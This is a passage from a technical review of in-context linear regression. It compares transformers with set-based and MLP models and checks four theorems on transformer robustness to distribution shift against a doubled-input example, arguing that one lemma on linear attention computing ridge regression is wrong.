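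The noiseless rows are a better measure of how well the models solve regression. The small DeepOSets model beats the transformer in one dimension, but in five its error is about 20 times the transformer's. Letting pairs of examples interact closes part of that gap. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that high-dimensional problems are difficult for their method. Garg and colleagues tested in 20 dimensions, where these results suggest a simple set-based model is unlikely to match a transformer, even without a shift.

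### What the universality theorems rule out

An architecture is universal in context if a large enough network can approximate any continuous function of a context and a query as closely as desired, over a bounded set of contexts and queries. Furuya and colleagues prove this for deep transformers without normalisation, and show that one transformer with tokens of fixed size can handle contexts of any length. Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, prove a version for MLPs with trainable activation functions, on contexts whose order doesn't matter. They conclude that universality can't explain the transformer's advantage, which probably comes from inductive bias (the kinds of solution that an architecture favours) or more stable training.

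These theorems bound the error on every prompt in the bounded set, however rare, so they still apply when the covariance changes, provided that the inputs and labels stay within that set. Ridge regression is a continuous function of the prompt, so some MLP and some deep transformer can approximate it across a wide range of covariances. OLS is harder to approximate because its answer can jump when the examples stop spanning the input space. If a large enough network fails within the bounded set, the cause is therefore the weights found by training, whereas a single linear layer can also fail because its architecture is too limited.

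These results don't show which weights training finds. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) goes further and proves that, under suitable assumptions, MLPs reach the best possible rate of convergence, but its result is for classification.

The theorem for DeepOSets has a similar scope, but its proof wrongly assumes that a continuous one-to-one map exists from a cube of several dimensions onto an interval. The claim that n examples need only n + 1 summed features is therefore wrong in general. For a single example, it would require a continuous map that compresses a high-dimensional input into two numbers without losing information, which is impossible. Summing more features fixes this, so the error affects only the required size of the network.

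### Is attention the cause?

The experiment of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz can't show that attention made the transformers more robust, because the networks differed in too many other ways. The 12-layer transformer has about 9.5 million parameters, while a set-based network with 26 layers of 500 units has about 6.5 million and the shallower ones have far fewer. The set-based networks also seem to have been harder to train, since the deepest one learned only after they cut its learning rate to a tenth. Some of the gap on familiar prompts may therefore come from training rather than architecture.

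Normalisation is the most serious confound for the shift tests. In standard use, batch normalisation rescales test inputs with means and variances stored during training, so the set-based networks use more constants from the pretraining distribution at test time. GPT-2's layer normalisation computes these statistics from each token. The final normalisation that Naim and colleagues studied also bounds GPT-2's predictions, while a ReLU network has no such limit. This difference in normalisation alone could account for erratic behaviour in the set-based networks and gradual decline in the transformers.

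Newer comparisons don't separate these factors. Shreshtth and colleagues compare feedforward networks, Deep Sets and transformers as fast substitutes for Bayesian computation, but their mismatch experiments vary the noise distribution family. Tong and Pehlevan's results are also evidence against a general advantage for attention. Their Mixer, which doesn't use attention, matched the transformer on regression, and their MLPs handled a changed scale better in the tasks that required comparing points.

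## How can other papers prove that transformers are robust to distribution shift?

Four recent papers prove that transformers stay accurate under distribution shift. Their results are mostly compatible with the failure of the single linear layer, because the papers either use "shift" to mean something other than a new input covariance or prove bounds loose enough to allow the failure. One lemma does contradict the exact solution of the linear layer, and that lemma is wrong.

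We can compare the theorems on one test case. Pretraining uses inputs with identity covariance. At test time, we double every input, including the query, and still use w to generate the labels. A linear attention layer pretrained on long prompts then predicts four times the correct value.

### What each theorem allows to change

Two of the papers change only the distribution of tasks. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) studies softmax transformers that predict the values of an unknown smooth function from examples. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies linear regression with one layer of linear attention, the model that fails on doubled inputs.

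The other two involve the inputs as well. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets the joint distribution of inputs and labels change. *Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) uses "distribution shift" to mean differences between contexts. All of its contexts, in pretraining and at test time, come from the same source.

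Three of the papers prove error bounds for an empirical risk minimiser, the model with the lowest average loss on the pretraining data among all models of a given architecture and size. They assume that training has found this model and don't show that gradient descent would find it. The results on the single linear layer, by contrast, come from analysing the training process.

| Paper | Model | What may differ at test time | Cost of the difference | Weights covered |
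|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Softmax transformer with at least three layers | Distribution of tasks, but not of inputs | Vanishes with a larger model and more pretraining | Empirical risk minimiser |
| Zhang, Zhang and Liu | One layer of linear attention | Distribution of task vectors, but not of inputs | Grows with the size of the shift | Global optimum of pretraining |
| Liu and colleagues | Softmax transformer on a bounded domain | Distribution of tasks, inputs and labels | Proportional to the size of the shift | Empirical risk minimiser |
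| Liu and Zhou | Attention with learned features, then a ReLU layer | Nothing, although contexts differ from one another | Vanishes with more pretraining contexts | One theorem shows that good weights exist, another covers the empirical risk minimiser |

### When only the tasks change

Ma and colleagues compare the transformer with the Bayes-optimal predictor for the pretraining tasks. Their Proposition 2.1 splits the error on test tasks into two parts:

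```
error ≤ 4R √( (χ² + 1) · E ) + 2 · (error of the Bayes-optimal predictor)
```

R is a limit on the size of the functions' values, and the model clips its predictions to the same limit. E is the amount by which the transformer's pretraining loss exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the shift. It is the average, over the pretraining tasks, of the squared ratio of each task's probability at test time to its probability in pretraining, minus 1.

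A larger transformer with more pretraining data can make E as small as desired, so the first part vanishes. The second part doesn't depend on how likely each task is. For functions of smoothness β on d-dimensional inputs, with n examples, the Bayes-optimal predictor's error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for every function that pretraining could have produced. In five dimensions, the error falls as n^(−4/9) for smoothness 2 and n^(−8/13) for smoothness 4. By Theorem 4.2, the transformer achieves the general rate on all test distributions whose χ² is below a chosen limit. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate, even one that knows the test distribution.

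The constant in the theorem doesn't depend on the limit on χ², but larger shifts still require a larger model and more data, because E has to shrink in proportion to 1/(χ² + 1) to keep the first part of the bound fixed. In a simulation with a 24-layer transformer and 30 examples per prompt, the errors were similar with and without a shift in the functions.

Theorem 4.2 doesn't cover doubled inputs. In this framework a task is a joint distribution of inputs and labels, and every pretraining task has the same input distribution. A task with doubled inputs therefore has probability zero in pretraining, which makes χ² infinite. Clipping still limits the error, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays below the error of always predicting zero. Ma and colleagues say that further training on the new data may help with tasks outside the pretraining support.

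Proposition 2.1 is more general and could cover doubled inputs if pretraining included some. If 1% of pretraining prompts and all test prompts have doubled inputs, then χ² + 1 is 100, and the shift multiplies the first part of the bound by only 10. A large transformer can make that part vanish by reducing E, but a single linear layer can't because no fixed preconditioner suits both input scales.

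The result of Zhang, Zhang and Liu also keeps the inputs fixed, as standard Gaussian vectors. They measure the shift in the task vectors by Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move). For any test distribution within distance ρ of a reference distribution, they bound the error by

```
error without the shift + C₁ ρ √(d/m) + C₂ ρ²/√N + O(1/N)
```

where m is the dimension of each attention head. From this they conclude that the tolerable shift grows as √m, so that larger models are safer.

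We can check this against the exact solution for noiseless prompts. With d = 20 and 40 examples in both pretraining and test prompts, the trained layer's expected squared error is 0.344 times the average of ‖w‖². If the reference distribution is the standard Gaussian, the worst distribution within distance ρ gives an error of

```
0.344 (√20 + ρ)²
```

At ρ = √20, or about 4.5, the worst-case shift doubles every task vector. The squared error then rises from 6.9 to 27.5, while the normalised error stays at 0.344. The error can therefore grow with ρ, as in the bound. But m doesn't appear in the exact formula, because a single head of dimension d can represent every preconditioner, and making it larger changes nothing at the optimum. The factor √(d/m) comes from the proof's assumption about how the model's sensitivity scales with head dimension.

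Two kinds of evidence in the paper seem to support the effect of size. In synthetic tests, the tolerable shift grew as about m^0.45, which is hard to reconcile with the exact solution once m exceeds d. The second test flipped some of the labels in prompts given to 21 pretrained language models. Among Qwen2.5 models with eight examples, the fraction of labels that could be flipped while accuracy stayed above 70% rose from 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.59 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper describes flipping at most half of the labels, so it is unclear how it measured 0.59. A model that stays accurate when most labels are wrong is probably relying on what it learned in pretraining rather than on the examples.

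This theorem covers doubling the task vector w but not doubling the inputs, although both changes double every label. In the small prompt from the first section, with the preconditioner diag(1/2, 1), either change makes the correct answer 8, but the layer predicts 8 when w doubles and 32 when the inputs double.

### When the inputs may change

Theorem 12 of Liu and colleagues allows the inputs to change. It applies to predictors whose output changes at a limited rate as the context or the query changes, and their Theorem 1 shows that softmax transformers on a bounded domain have this property. The difference between the test error and the pretraining error is then at most a constant C times a Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of tasks. Theorem 13 extends this to the empirical risk minimiser with k examples in the prompt. It adds terms that shrink with more pretraining tasks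 and longer prompts, but the term for the shift does not shrink with more data.

The theorem requires a bounded domain, and Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so we have to truncate them far from the origin before it applies. It then covers doubled inputs as long as the domain contains them. We can calculate the distance between the old and new tasks exactly, since moving every pair (x, y) to (2x, 2y) turns one into the other with the least movement. This distance is the average length of a pair, about 6 for d = 20 and standard Gaussian task vectors.

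The constant C depends on the loss and on how fast predictions can change. An accurate predictor's output has to change with the query at rate ‖w‖, which averages about 4.5. With absolute error as the loss, C is then at least about 10.8, and the upper bound on the error is at least 65. Always predicting zero gives an average absolute error of about 7 on the doubled inputs. The theorem therefore applies to this case but doesn't rule out a complete failure.

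The bound is loose even without a shift. One of its terms falls as k^(−1/21) for 20-dimensional inputs and a single label, so halving that term takes about two million times as many examples. In Liu and colleagues' example of a shift, the distribution of regression coefficients changes but the input distribution doesn't. Their experiments also keep the input distribution fixed, although one test adds label noise that was absent in pretraining.

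In Liu and Zhou's setting, the input distribution differs from context to context, much as the covariance did in the varied pretraining of earlier sections. They call their models linear transformers because the amount of computation grows linearly with context length. The models are not linear in the sense used for the single layer, since attention operates on features learned by small neural networks and a ReLU layer follows it.

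Their Theorem 13 shows that a network of this type with size parameter n can approximate the best predictor with a squared error proportional to 1/n. Theorem 15 gives a rate for the empirical risk minimiser, which depends on how strongly the contexts differ from a Gaussian reference distribution. Here N is the number of pretraining contexts. Under one moderate choice of the constants, the error falls as N^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes 16 times as many contexts. The theorem also requires N³ tokens per context, which is a billion tokens each for 1,000 contexts.

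These theorems don't apply to doubled inputs if pretraining never contained any. Theorem 15 bounds only the average error over contexts from the pretraining source, although a remark in the paper describes error bounds for every target distribution that meets its conditions. If 1% of the contexts had doubled inputs, the error on those contexts could be up to 100 times the average, and it would still go to zero with more pretraining.

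Even then, the theorem wouldn't usefully cover in-context linear regression. Liu and Zhou's contexts contain inputs without labels, so they give no information about a task vector drawn independently of the inputs. If such vectors average to zero, the best prediction from these contexts is zero, and the model that the theorem describes would learn to predict zero whether or not the inputs are doubled.

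### Why low pretraining error doesn't settle the doubled prompt

Errors on rare prompts add very little to the pretraining loss, which is why Ahuja and Lopez-Paz could expose differences between models by shifting the inputs. Doubling the inputs produces prompts that almost never occur in pretraining. A prompt of 40 examples in 20 dimensions has 800 input coordinates, whose squares sum to about 800 in pretraining and about 3,200 after doubling. The probability that a pretraining prompt's sum reaches 3,200 is below 10^(−280), so a squared error of a million on all such prompts would add less than 10^(−270) to the pretraining loss.

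The theorem of Ma and colleagues needs a limit on probability ratios because, without one, a model that is nearly Bayes-optimal in pretraining could make any predictions on the test prompts. The limit can also exclude harmless shifts. For example, if the task vectors w are standard Gaussian in pretraining, the χ² divergence becomes infinite once the test vectors are √2 times as large, although the normalised error of the linear layer doesn't depend on the size of w.

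A bound proportional to the distance between distributions doesn't use probability ratios, but it allows large errors when the distance is large. The proof of Theorem 12 in Liu and colleagues uses only the limited rate of change, so the theorem also holds for the single linear layer on a bounded domain. On doubled inputs, the bound is at least 65 and the layer's average absolute error is about 21, a failure that any theorem covering this layer must allow.

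### Which conflicts are real?

All four main theorems are consistent with the failure on doubled inputs. They can seem to conflict with it because "shift" and "linear transformer" mean different things in different papers, or because a bound that grows with the shift is misread as a guarantee of good predictions.

The real conflict is with Lemma 3.1, where Zhang, Zhang and Liu claim that a trained layer of linear attention computes ridge regression exactly, including the inverse of XᵀX + λI. If that were true, doubling the inputs would do no harm, because the ridge predictor is Bayes-optimal for any input distribution. But on the small prompt with doubled inputs and λ = 1, ridge regression predicts about 7.5, close to the correct 8, while the layer with preconditioner diag(1/2, 1) predicts 32.

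The proof starts from the result of Ahn and colleagues that one linear attention layer takes a single gradient step, and then replaces that step with the exact solution of the regression problem, which is generally different. The lemma also cites Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, but they derived a fixed preconditioner, not an inverse that changes with the prompt. Adding heads doesn't help, because the outputs of several linear heads add up to the output of one head with a different preconditioner. The paper reports that the proof assistant Lean 4 verified the key derivations of its main theorem and corollaries, but this doesn't cover the lemma, which is in an earlier section.

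To prove robustness to covariate shift, a theorem must show that the error stays small when the input covariance changes. Theorem 7 on looped transformers shows this only for variances inside the pretraining range, and doubling the inputs pushes the variances above that range.
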